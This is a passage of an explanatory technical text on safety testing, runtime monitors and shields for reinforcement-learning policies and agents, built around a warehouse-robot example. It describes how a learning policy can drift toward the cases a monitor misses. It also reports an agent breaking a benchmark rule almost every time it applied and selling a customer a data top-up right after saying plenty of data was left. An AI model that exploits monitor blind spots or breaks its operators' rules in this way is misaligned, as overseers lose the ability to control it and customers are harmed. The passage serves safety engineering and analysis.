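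Common confidence intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, are valid for a number of runs chosen in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if someone recomputes such an interval after every run, then for some true rates it is certain to exclude the true rate at some point. The paper studies a related problem, estimating unknown probabilities inside a model, and reports that most earlier methods for that problem reuse the full error allowance at every check, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

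One solution is to schedule the checks in advance and give each a share of the 5%. The choice of shares affects how low the bound can go. Suppose the team checks every 1,000 trips and halves the share each time, so the first check gets 2.5% and the second 1.25%. Even with no violations, the bound then never falls below 0.069%, because the shares shrink as fast as the evidence grows. Kueffner and colleagues prove that halving at evenly spaced checks has this defect in general. If check number $i$ instead gets $1/(i(i+1))$ of the 5%, the bound reaches 0.05% after 18,000 clean trips.

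A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every point in the series. The team can then look whenever it likes and stop as soon as the bound is low enough. Kueffner and colleagues build some of theirs by keeping a score for every possible rate $q$. In a simple version, the score after $n$ runs with $k$ violations is

$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k (1-u)^{n-k}\, du}{q^k (1-q)^{n-k}}$$

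The score for a rate $q$ is the probability of the observed record averaged over all possible rates, divided by its probability if the true rate is $q$. A high score means that $q$ fits the record poorly compared with the alternatives. If $q$ is the true rate, the score has an expected value of 1 after every run, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore rule out every $q$ whose score reaches 20.

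This freedom makes the bound looser. After 1,000 clean trips, the simple version gives a bound of 0.99% instead of 0.3%, and reaching 0.05% takes about 26,300 clean trips. Giving more weight to low rates in the average would reduce that number. A team that can commit to a fixed number of trips is still better off doing so.

Retraining raises a similar problem. If a policy fails and the team adjusts the penalty, retrains, and tests again on the same recorded situations, those situations are no longer fresh data. After enough rounds, the team will have tuned the policy to those situations.

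### When use differs from the test

A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the team runs its 5,990 trips at night, when foot traffic is a tenth of its usual level. A robot that always takes the shortcut then has a 74% chance of a clean record. A clean record gives a bound of 0.05%, which is correct for the night shift, where the true rate is 0.005%. More night trips would tighten that bound, but they would give no information about the day shift.

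GS and colleagues measured how much a policy's failure rate can change under noise. On a task in which a simple robot must reach a goal, their TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 2.9% of episodes under ideal conditions and passed the test. When they added random noise to its sensor readings and actions, scaled to 10% of each quantity's range, it failed in 68%. These failures include unfinished tasks, so they don't all involve danger. For the car task, episodes over the cost budget are also reported separately. The same amount of noise raised their share from 3.0% to 14.2%, while the overall failure rate rose from 4.6% to 84%.

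Almost all of this came from the sensors. With noise on the actions alone, the car policy's failure rate was 4.35%, slightly lower than without noise, and its upper bound of 4.84% was low enough to pass. The true rate is so close to the 5% threshold that whether the policy passes depends on chance, even with 10,000 episodes, and noisy steering is unlikely to have made the car safer.

GS and colleagues use such results to map the range of conditions in which a policy passes. A team could do the same for the warehouse, varying foot traffic and camera quality instead of noise. It would still have to guess which conditions matter, but checks during operation can catch some of what it misses.

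The system can also change. Huang defines a deployment as the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of them may change the runs. For the robot, new camera software can invalidate an old test even if the policy is the same. Huang also distinguishes a result on a named set of test cases from a bound on risk in use. The 114 phone-company tasks are a published benchmark, not a random sample of real customers' requests, so a clean record on them applies only to the benchmark until someone establishes how the real requests compare.

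### HC-RLHF, a test built into training

HC-RLHF makes a safety test part of the learning algorithm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed it from Safe RLHF, the method that tunes a language model under a limit on average cost. They use the *Seldonian framework*, a general design from 2019 for learning algorithms that must meet a requirement with a stated probability:

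$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\text{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns after training on data $D$, and $g$ measures how far that result exceeds the limit. In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the average cost, as in Safe RLHF, minus the limit $\tau$.

The procedure first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training optimizes the model for the training prompts, so a low cost on them is weak evidence of a low cost on other prompts.

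The next step is to train a candidate model against a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c] \le \tau$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c]$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c]$ are the average and the standard deviation of the costs in training. The factor $K(\delta)$ sets the safety margin, which is wider when the test set is small. Training enforces this limit with an adjustable multiplier, so the rule is just as soft at this stage as in Safe RLHF. The margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the test, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

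The candidate then answers the $m$ prompts in the test set, and the cost model scores the answers. From their average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.645 for 95% confidence with a large test set. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the second term is 0.13. If the limit is zero, a candidate with an average of −0.10 fails and one with −0.15 passes.

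If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", which the framework counts as a safe outcome, and the team can, for example, go back to its previous model. Most learning algorithms instead return the best policy they have found, whether or not it meets the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that each run of the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. The chance that a returned model is unsafe can still be higher than $\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.05 and training produces an unsafe candidate every time, up to 5% of runs would return a model, and every one of those models would be unsafe.

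The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples unless rare, extreme costs dominate the average. Suppose, as an exaggerated case, that 1 answer in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and all the others have a cost of −1. The true average is about +1, but a test on 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no extreme answer, in which case the model passes. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if the costs have known limits, but it usually gives a wider bound. The guarantee also requires that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

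### How HC-RLHF performed

The experiments used three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, though not every experiment covered all three. To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta$ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. By the formula for clean records, 30 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the permitted 10%. That bound is optimistic, because the runs drew their training data from the same pool and so were not fully independent. Every candidate passed its test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

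A second experiment, on the LLaMA model, used 72,000 prompts for training, 4,000 for the test and five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Each limit had only one trial, so this is suggestive at best. The pessimistic margin may be enough to explain the difference, since it lowers the average cost further.

GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and judged the HC-RLHF LLaMA model more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55% of them and less helpful on 30%. It judged the HC-RLHF model more harmless on 46% and less harmless on 29%. Qwen2.5-3B also became more helpful, as measured by the learned reward model. The extra caution apparently didn't make these models less helpful, which is a little surprising.

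The test's main weakness is that it bounds only the average harm according to a cost model, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. In the example above, a candidate passed with an average cost of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 5. If its costs follow a bell curve, 49% of its answers are on the unsafe side of zero. HC-RLHF's actual models did far better, with the cost model rating between 97% and 99% of their answers as safe.

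The Seldonian framework would allow a stricter requirement, in which $g$ is the share of unsafe answers minus a limit. Safe answers then couldn't cancel unsafe ones, and the test could use the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 40 unsafe answers to 4,000 test prompts, the team could state that at most about 1.3% of answers are unsafe. This figure would still depend on the cost model's judgement and on the mix of prompts.

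### Rules that never came into play

Suppose the warehouse also requires the robot to leave the zone if a person approaches while the robot is inside. If nobody approaches during the test, the robot will have a perfect record on this rule even if it has never learned to react to people. An "if" rule is satisfied whenever its condition, or trigger, never occurs, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*.

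Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, looks for this in policies trained on rules in temporal logic. One example is a grid on which the agent must reach a goal and avoid holes. It must also visit a "reset" square at some point after any visit to an "act" square:

$$\mathrm{F}\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hole} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{G}(\text{act} \rightarrow \mathrm{F}\,\text{reset})$$

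Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole: one goes through "act" and later "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, so a success rate can't show which one a policy takes.

Bacchiani checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, so the reset rule had no effect on it, but the path through both squares would not. The *vacuity score* of a policy is the share of its successful runs in which the rule had no effect. It is 1 for a policy that always avoids "act" and 0 for one that always goes through both squares.

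A high vacuity score may be due to the environment, since in some environments no successful policy can trigger the rule. Bacchiani therefore also calculates the lowest vacuity score that any comparably successful policy could have. On the grid, that minimum is 0, so a policy with a score of 1 could have triggered the rule and been comparably successful. Avoiding the trigger may be good behaviour, as it is for the robot that goes the long way round, but then the test provides no evidence about what the robot would do if a blocked aisle forced it through the zone.

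To test whether the rule made any difference in training, a team can weaken it, retrain and compare the two policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can mislead when the reward depends only on satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the strict version with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal in both cases. Any difference between the trained policies may then only reflect which of several equally good policies the algorithm happened to find.

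A simpler precaution is to report how often each rule's trigger occurred. Huang does this for 20 rules in the phone-company runs. One rule prohibits the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing a record that the contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of 456 runs, or 6.6%, but the rule applied in only 32 runs, so the agent broke it almost every time it could. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. Another rule, to read the bill before requesting a payment, had no violations, but it applied in only 84 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 3.5%, not the 0.66% calculated from all 456 runs.

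Even a rule that is triggered often may not achieve its purpose. The agent also had to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and it did so in all 181 runs in which it sold one. In one of those runs, it checked twice, told the customer that there was plenty of data left, and then sold a top-up. That run counts as compliant because the rule requires only the check.

Counting triggers also makes a test result easier to apply to new conditions. Suppose the robot crosses the zone on 1,000 test trips without a violation, and a person comes near on 50 of them. The upper bound on the chance of a violation is then 5.8% per encounter. If 5% of trips involve an encounter, the bound per trip is 0.29%, about the same as before. If 20% do, as on a busier shift, it rises to 1.2%, assuming the robot behaves the same way in each encounter. The team can lower these bounds much faster by staging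 encounters with dummies than by running more trips through an empty zone.

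## Runtime monitors and enforced overrides

A safety test ends before the policy goes into use, so it can't stop the robot if someone later walks into the crossing zone. A *runtime monitor*, which checks the rule while the system runs, might stop it, depending on how early it detects the problem and what it can do in response.

### Reporting, predicting and replacing

The simplest monitor reports a violation after it happens. In the warehouse, it would read the positions of the robot and the people and log an entry whenever both are in the zone. The team can use the log to estimate the violation rate or to halt the robot before its next trip, but this monitor can't prevent the first violation.

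A predictive monitor raises an alarm while there is still time to act. How early the alarm must come depends on who responds. If a supervisor takes 5 seconds to press the stop button and the robot takes 2 seconds to brake, the alarm has to come at least 7 seconds before the predicted violation.

A shield blocks or replaces the action itself, so it is the only one of the three that can enforce a rule without help.

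The same distinctions apply to software agents that place orders or send messages. Besanson puts checks before, during and after each action, and notes that a check after an action can prevent only the next action. Doubtful cases go to a person, and if the person doesn't answer in time, the system refuses the action. Refusal is usually a safe fallback for a purchase order, but a robot moving at speed has no equivalent because it keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

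How well a check works also depends on where it is placed. An instruction in a language model's prompt is the weakest option because the model may not follow it. An ordering tool that itself rejects large orders is much harder to get around. Besanson also advises against checks that call another language model, because they are slow and unpredictable in the same way as the agent they supervise.

### What a shield needs

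A shield needs a rule that a program can check at every step, a model that predicts far enough ahead, and a backup action that is still safe when the shield uses it. The warehouse rule is easy to check, but the other two requirements are harder to meet.

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and takes 2 seconds and 1.5 metres to stop. A shield that looks 0.1 seconds ahead would react when the robot is 15 centimetres from the zone, which is 1.35 metres too late. Braking can keep the robot out only if it starts at least 1.5 metres before the edge, so the shield has to decide by that point whether the robot may cross.

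If the zone is 4.5 metres wide, the robot needs 4 seconds to get from that point to the far side (ignoring its own length). A person walking at up to 2 metres per second can cover 8 metres in that time, so the shield must stop the robot if anyone is within 8 metres of the zone. If the shield's sensor data can be half a second old, the distance rises to 9 metres.

Before the robot enters the zone, its backup action is to brake. Inside the zone, braking would leave it standing where people walk, so the backup is to keep going. A shield that always braked could therefore cause the violation it was meant to prevent. Continuing is safe only because the shield checked the surroundings before letting the robot pass the last point from which it could stop before the zone. In general, a shield should permit an action only if a safe backup will still exist afterwards. This keeps the system inside the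 viability kernel that Massiani and colleagues describe.

With all this in place, the robot obeys the original rule on every trip, whatever the policy proposes, provided that the shield's model is accurate and its sensors and backup work as expected. The robot could still break the rule if someone runs at 4 metres per second, the camera misses a person, or a wet floor doubles the braking distance. Even so, a shield has an advantage over a penalty, because a safety officer can check a top walking speed or a braking distance. The shield does slow the robot down, because it will often stop for people who were never going to enter the zone.

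### From Simplex to RECREG

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trace shielding back to the Simplex architecture, a control design from the 1990s. Simplex pairs a new controller with a simpler, trusted one that takes over when the new one gets too close to the limits of safe operation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. In their approach, a program builds the shield from a formula in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment, called a *safety abstraction*.

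The abstraction contains only what matters for safety and usually assumes the worst about everything else. If it covers the real system, the shield works from the first step of training. But someone has to write the abstraction, and Goodall and Belardinelli consider the approach practical only for known environments or simple rules. Later shields replaced worst-case assumptions with probabilities and blocked actions that were too risky. Some newer shields learn the model from data.

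RECREG is a *recovery-based* shield, which means that it also learns its backup. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. At step $t$, the shield lets the task policy's action $a$ through only if

$$\Pr\big(\text{violation} \mid a \text{ now, backup policy afterwards}\big) < \epsilon_t$$

Otherwise the backup policy acts. The per-step limits $\epsilon_t$ must sum to at most $\epsilon$, the permitted violation probability for the whole run. If $\epsilon$ = 0.01 is split equally over 100 steps, each step gets 0.0001. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares overly conservative in most cases. They suggest deducting only each step's immediate risk from $\epsilon$ and carrying the rest forward.

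They prove that the violation probability of the shielded system stays within $\epsilon$ for any task policy, even one that always proposes the worst action. The proof requires a backup policy that is safe enough from the starting states, and a shield that checks the risk correctly. The second condition is the difficult one, and RECREG has three modes for it:

- The exact mode assumes that the designer knows all the transition probabilities. The guarantee then holds from the start of training.
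- The model-based mode estimates these probabilities by counting what happened after each action. Its guarantee needs a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2$, where $H$ is how many steps ahead the shield looks and $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the limit per step. With $H$ = 10 and $\epsilon'$ = 0.0001, that is 10 billion visits, before multiplying by the number of states and some smaller factors.
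- The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. Its guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

In small simulated worlds, RECREG almost always reached its target safety probability, and most of the shortfalls came in the larger of these worlds. On a media-streaming task with a target of 0.96, the measured safety probability in exact mode was 0.951 ± 0.009, which Goodall and Belardinelli count as meeting the target within sampling error.

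They also tested a version with neural networks on the video game Seaquest, where one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A shield could not enforce a rule that only said "eventually surface", because no finite sequence of steps violates it (it has no bad prefix). Adding the deadline makes the rule enforceable, but the automaton then needs 31 states to count the steps. The neural network version had a low violation rate, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

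RECREG limits the probability of a violation rather than forbidding violations outright. Readers can't tell from the word "shield" alone which of the two a system does.

### A one-step check with a backup controller

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler shield, which they call run-time assurance. They simulated systems that fall over without constant correction: a pendulum balanced upright, a pole on a moving cart, and a *quadrotor* (a four-rotor drone) moving in a vertical plane.

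The learned policy chooses an action and how long to hold it before it observes the system again. Longer holds reduce sensing, computing and communication, so the policy receives extra reward for them. They are also riskier, because nothing corrects the system during a hold.

Before each hold, the shield predicts the tilt at the end of it:

$$\hat q = q + \tau\,\dot q + \tfrac12\,\tau^2\,\ddot q$$

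Here $q$ is the current tilt, $\dot q$ is its rate of change, $\tau$ is the length of the hold, and $\ddot q$ is the acceleration from a *linearised* model, a straight-line approximation that is accurate near the upright position. If the predicted tilt is beyond a threshold or the position is close to its limit, a backup controller takes over and uses the shortest possible hold. The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that sets the correcting force in proportion to the current errors.

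The pendulum's tilt threshold is 8.6 degrees. Suppose the pendulum leans at 4 degrees and is tipping further at 15 degrees per second, and the policy proposes a torque that exactly balances gravity, so the predicted acceleration is zero. Holding that torque for 0.2 seconds gives a predicted tilt of 7 degrees, so the action passes. Holding it for 0.4 seconds gives 10 degrees, so the backup acts instead for 0.05 seconds.

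The threshold has to leave the backup enough torque to recover. At a lean of more than 10.5 degrees, the backup would need more torque than the motor can supply, so Haroon and colleagues set the threshold below that. However, the torque the backup needs also depends on how fast the pendulum is tipping. With their settings, a pendulum that is leaning 8.6 degrees and still tipping at more than about 7 degrees per second needs more torque than the motor can supply.

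### The same check as a penalty

Haroon and colleagues then removed the override and used the same one-step check to apply a penalty. Whenever the predicted tilt exceeded the threshold, the system still carried out the action, but the policy lost reward in proportion to an adjustable multiplier. This is unusually close to a direct test of softening, because the rule, the prediction and the basic learning algorithm stayed the same.

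They trained each version with three random seeds per task and ran 100 test episodes per seed, each up to 50 seconds. A "hard violation" is a time step with the tilt beyond the threshold. Tilt ends an episode only at 60 degrees for the pendulum and 30 degrees for the planar quadrotor, so a hard violation isn't a crash. The best checkpoint is the saved version with the highest average reward per step, so it was not chosen for safety alone.

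| Task | Average hold, override | Average hold, penalty | Violations with penalty, best checkpoint | Violations with penalty, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 35.40% | 59.35% |

The holds are from the best checkpoints. With the override, Haroon and colleagues report no hard violations on any task, for either the best or the final model. The penalty version had shorter holds and more violations. Its multiplier was supposed to keep the rate of predicted violations at 1%, but on the quadrotor the rate was about 35 times that, even at the best checkpoint.

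The final pendulum figure is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so some training runs went far worse than others. The low figure for the final cart-and-pole models is misleading because many of their episodes ended early when the system failed.

The experiments used only three seeds and one set of tuning parameters for the penalty, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. The learning algorithm also seems to matter a great deal. For a fourth task, a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, Haroon and colleagues switched to *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which has an entropy bonus. The penalty version had no hard violations there either, and its holds were slightly longer than with the override (0.312 seconds against 0.302), though this comparison used a single seed. They credit the entropy bonus, which they think kept the policy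 away from the threshold.

The override also didn't make every policy safe on its own. The final quadrotor policies in the first comparison still triggered it on 12% of decisions. The zero result came from the policy and the shield together, so engineers shouldn't expect it to hold if they later remove the shield to save computing time.

### How far the proof goes

Haroon and colleagues state that the zero holds "by construction", but their proof shows only that a *Lyapunov function* $V$, a single number that measures how far the system is from balance, never rises while the backup is in control. The proof applies to the linearised system and assumes that the backup never commands more force than is available.

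Even then, the tilt can grow while $V$ falls, because $V$ combines tilt with speed and other errors. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly imply that the tilt stays below the threshold.

The pendulum example shows this gap. With a hold of 0.3 seconds, the predicted tilt is 4 + 15 × 0.3 = 8.5 degrees, which passes the check. But the prediction assumes constant acceleration, while gravity pulls harder as the pendulum leans further and the torque stays the same. Under the paper's linear model, the tilt reaches about 9.6 degrees, so a hard violation occurs without triggering an override. The trained policies may never have reached this state. In that case, the zero violations recorded are a test result, and 100 clean episodes for one policy put an upper bound of about 3% on its chance of a violation per episode.

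A separate result covers the nonlinear dynamics, but only very close to equilibrium and for a controller that updates continuously. For the planar quadrotor, it applies within a distance of 0.009 of equilibrium, in the combined units of the state variables, while the test episodes start up to 0.3 metres off target in each direction. Haroon and colleagues say the true safe region is much larger, which is likely, but the proof doesn't establish it.

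On the 12-state quadrotor, the condition for the main proof fails. When the backup holds each action for 0.04 seconds, the shortest hold allowed, some errors in the linearised model grow by 19% per step. Haroon and colleagues chose this case to see how the method performs without its certificate. The trained policy never triggered the override in their tests, including tests with a 30% change in mass. That is a good result for the policy, but the tests provide no evidence on whether the backup would work, because it never took over.

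The pendulum tests put more strain on the backup. With a constant disturbance equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, the override took over on 89% of decisions, but every episode ran to the end. The average hold fell from 0.389 to 0.079 seconds, so the system lost nearly all the efficiency it had learned. A shield is meant to sacrifice efficiency before safety, but this works only for disturbances that the backup can handle.

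### When the checker makes mistakes

In practice, checkers miss violations and enforcement sometimes fails. Besanson examines both problems in a simulation of a purchasing agent rewarded for total spending. Orders above €50,000 need approval. Each run has 1,000 orders, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

When the system only audited orders afterwards, an average of 26.8 unapproved large orders went through per run, all of which the audit recorded. A filter that caught a quarter of the cases reduced the number to 19.4. A check before each order reduced it to zero, both in SARC, the architecture that Besanson proposes, and in two simpler designs. The result therefore supports checking before the action, but it doesn't favour SARC over other ways of doing so.

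Auditing afterwards can still help when violations accumulate. The simulation also limited spending over any 24-hour period, and SARC responded to an overrun by slowing down later orders. This cut overruns from about 937 to 99 per run. The other designs had no such response, so the comparison shows little beyond the effect of slowing down orders.

Besanson then made the checker miss 10% of violations and the enforcement fail 5% of the time. An average of 3.66 large orders per run got through without approval. This is close to the expected number, since each violation had a 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% chance of getting through, and 14.5% of 26.8 is 3.9.

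The calculation shows that the remaining violations depend both on errors in the checker and the enforcement and on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule. At the same error rates, twice as many large orders would lead to about twice as many violations. The number of opportunities would stop mattering only if the checker were perfect. Besanson concludes that the violations depend on the errors rather than on the number of opportunities, but the simulation with errors never varied that number.

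Checking before the action also takes staff time. SARC sent 160 cases per 1,000 orders to human reviewers, some of them because the supplier was new. Besanson assumes each case takes six minutes, which adds up to 16 hours of work per 1,000 orders.

### Training with the shield on

A team can add a shield after training or use one during training as well. If the shield is on during training and the team doesn't penalize blocked actions, the policy has little incentive to stop proposing them. The warehouse robot could head for the zone on every trip, and the shield would stop it each time. The robot would be safe only because of the shield, since its policy would have learned nothing about avoiding people.

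Haroon and colleagues therefore subtract 100 units of reward for each override and 1,000 if the episode ends in failure. These penalties are again soft constraints, but as long as the shield works, badly chosen values make the robot slow or clumsy without making it unsafe. When they removed both the override and its penalty, the average hold at the best checkpoints fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The shield apparently helps the policy learn by letting it try long holds without ruining the episode.

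Goodall and Belardinelli give blocked actions a value of zero in training. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the policy gains nothing by proposing a blocked action. A team that copies this method has to check that assumption. For example, the warehouse robot loses a little reward for each second of a delivery, so on a slow trip the zero value of a blocked action could be higher than the value of any allowed action.

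Another problem arises when the shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, a common method when actions are continuous quantities such as speed or force. If $u$ is the proposed action and $s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$ describes the safe actions in state $x$, the shield carries out

$$\Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u}\; \tfrac12\,\|\tilde u-u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$$

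Suppose the robot may go no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. If the policy proposes 0.6, 1 or 3 metres per second, the monitor lowers the speed to 0.5 and the reward is the same. The policy therefore can't learn from the reward that 0.6 was nearly right and 3 was far too fast. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

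The effect of aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same action, depends on where the engineer puts the shield. If the shield counts as part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays the same and has to learn from experience that these proposals have the same result. If the shield is the last layer of the policy network, training calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the action carried out. When the shield enforces a speed limit, for example, that change is zero for proposals above the limit, so the policy gets no signal to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same for both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage with the shield inside the policy.

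The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the limit is 0.5 and the penalty weight is 1, a proposal of 0.6 loses 0.1 reward and a proposal of 3 loses 2.5, so the policy again has a reason to move toward the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including tests on real quadrotors, in which such penalties often gave better results than a fixed penalty or none. With suitable penalties, putting the shield inside the policy matched or beat the alternative across a range of tasks.

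The method also assumes that the safe actions form a *convex* set, with no gaps. This assumption could easily fail in the warehouse. At some moments, the robot might be safe moving slowly enough to stop or fast enough to clear the zone, but not at speeds in between. The designer then has to rule out one of the two safe ranges.

### When a policy learns what the monitor misses

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, which breaks the rule on 1 trip in 2,000, and the team adds a shield that misses 1 violation in 100. The probability of a violation per trip should fall from 0.0005 to 0.000005. At 100 trips a day, that is about one violation every five and a half years.

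The calculation assumes that the policy behaves the same way after the shield is added. But blocked trips earn less than completed ones, so a policy that is still learning will shift toward whatever the shield allows. That includes safe behaviour, but also unsafe behaviour that the shield fails to detect, and training doesn't favour one over the other because both earn full reward.

How much this matters depends on how the misses are distributed. If they are random, the policy can't learn from them. More often, a monitor works well in most conditions and badly in a few. In an extreme case, it misses every violation in a few conditions that account for 1% of crossings and catches all the others. If crossings are equally risky everywhere, the violation probability is 0.0005 times the share of crossings that happen in those conditions. It is 0.000005 at first, 0.00005 if the share grows to 10%,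 and 0.0005 if the policy ends up crossing only there. The shield would then almost never intervene, and the robot would be as dangerous as it was without one.

This can happen even if the policy does not represent the monitor at all, through the same process that led the robot to the shortcut. It also makes a falling number of alarms ambiguous evidence, since the number falls both when the policy becomes safer and when it drifts toward cases the monitor misses.

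There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Besanson's simulation can't measure it, because its error rates are fixed and the agent doesn't learn. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a related problem, in which a policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn a high reward if an inaccurate shield lets unsafe actions through early in training. Earlier work observed this in simulated robots. Their proof holds for any task policy as long as the shield checks the risk correctly, so drift is harmless unless the shield makes errors that the policy can exploit.

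A team can limit the drift by freezing the policy before use and by keeping at least one independent check whose results never enter the reward. It should also measure the miss rate again on the finished policy. If the shield catches all 300 staged violations, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. That bound applies to the mix of conditions the team staged, and a policy that has drifted may spend most of its time in other conditions.

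## What a record of softened rules contains and what it achieves

The warehouse team's penalty is a number in a training file, the test result is in a report, and the shield's assumptions about walking speed and braking distance are in its manual. Someone could read all three without learning that the original rule was "never". A softening record puts this information in one place, with one entry for each softened rule.

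No standard defines such a record, and there seems to be no research on whether keeping one makes systems safer. The case for it rests on reasoning from similar documents, which are themselves unsettled. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) called documentation standards for AI "inchoate". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still describes safety assurance for machines that learn as fragmented.

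### Logs and safety cases

An event log lists what a system did. The robot's log might show that it stopped at 14:32 because a person was 6 metres from the zone. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a strict version for language-model agents. A supervising program accepts or rejects every change the agents propose, and it adds exactly one entry per decision to a ledger that allows no deletions. If it rejects a change, the entry names the rule the change would have broken. An auditor can see from the ledger how the program applied its rules, but not whether the rules used to be stricter.

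A training log contains learning curves and settings, such as the average cost per episode and the size of the penalty. It doesn't show which rule the penalty replaced or who agreed to the change.

A safety case is much bigger than either. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS is a University of York method for building such arguments for machine-learning components, with six stages covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. A softening record could be another. It lists the softened rules, which the safety case can no longer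 treat as never broken, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe enough.

### An entry for the warehouse robot

A complete entry for the crossing-zone rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original rule | The robot must never be in the crossing zone while a person is there. |
| Replacement | Penalty of 5,000 units for each trip that breaks the rule. The shortcut gains 1 unit, so any penalty above 1,999 should be enough. |
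| Reason | The team had no model of people's movements that was good enough to enforce the rule during training. |
| Guarantee lost | The policy may enter the zone while a person is there. The penalty sets no limit on how often. |
| Test | 6,000 independent simulated trips without a violation, with foot traffic as on day shifts in August 2026. At 95% confidence, the policy alone breaks the rule on at most 0.05% of trips. |
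| Monitor | A shield brakes 1.5 metres before the zone if anyone is within 9 metres of it. |
| Monitor's assumptions | People walk at 2 metres per second or less, sensor data are at most half a second old, the robot can stop within 1.5 metres, and the camera misses nobody. |
| Owner | Site safety manager, who approved the change on 1 October 2026 |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |
| Reopen if | The team retrains the policy or changes the camera software, foot traffic doubles or halves, the shortcut gains more than 2 units, or the robot breaks the rule. |

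Some of the events in the last row follow from the penalty calculation. A penalty of 5,000 is no longer enough once the shortcut gains more than about 2.5 units, or once the chance of a violation falls below about 0.02%, which is 40% of the usual figure. If the team retrains the robot after a quiet season, it could therefore return to the crossing zone. If foot traffic doubles, the penalty becomes more effective, but the test result no longer applies.

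The entry keeps the test and the monitor in separate rows so that readers don't multiply the 0.05% by the shield's miss rate. That calculation would be wrong if the policy has drifted toward the cases the shield misses. The monitor's assumptions also have their own row. Zheng and colleagues advise engineers to document the conditions under which a learned component should work, such as sensor quality, delays and the operating environment, and to update this record whenever the model or its use changes.

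The entry has an expiry date because slow changes can go unnoticed. Even if none of the events in the last row happens, the safety manager has to decide in March whether to renew it.

### A 20-step limit that became an average

A published example shows how easily a rule can change without such an entry. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and tries it on a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The environment also has unsafe zones that could damage the goods. A hazard analysis found a substantial risk from about 20 time steps in these zones, so the requirement is that the vehicle must not be in one for longer than 20 steps.

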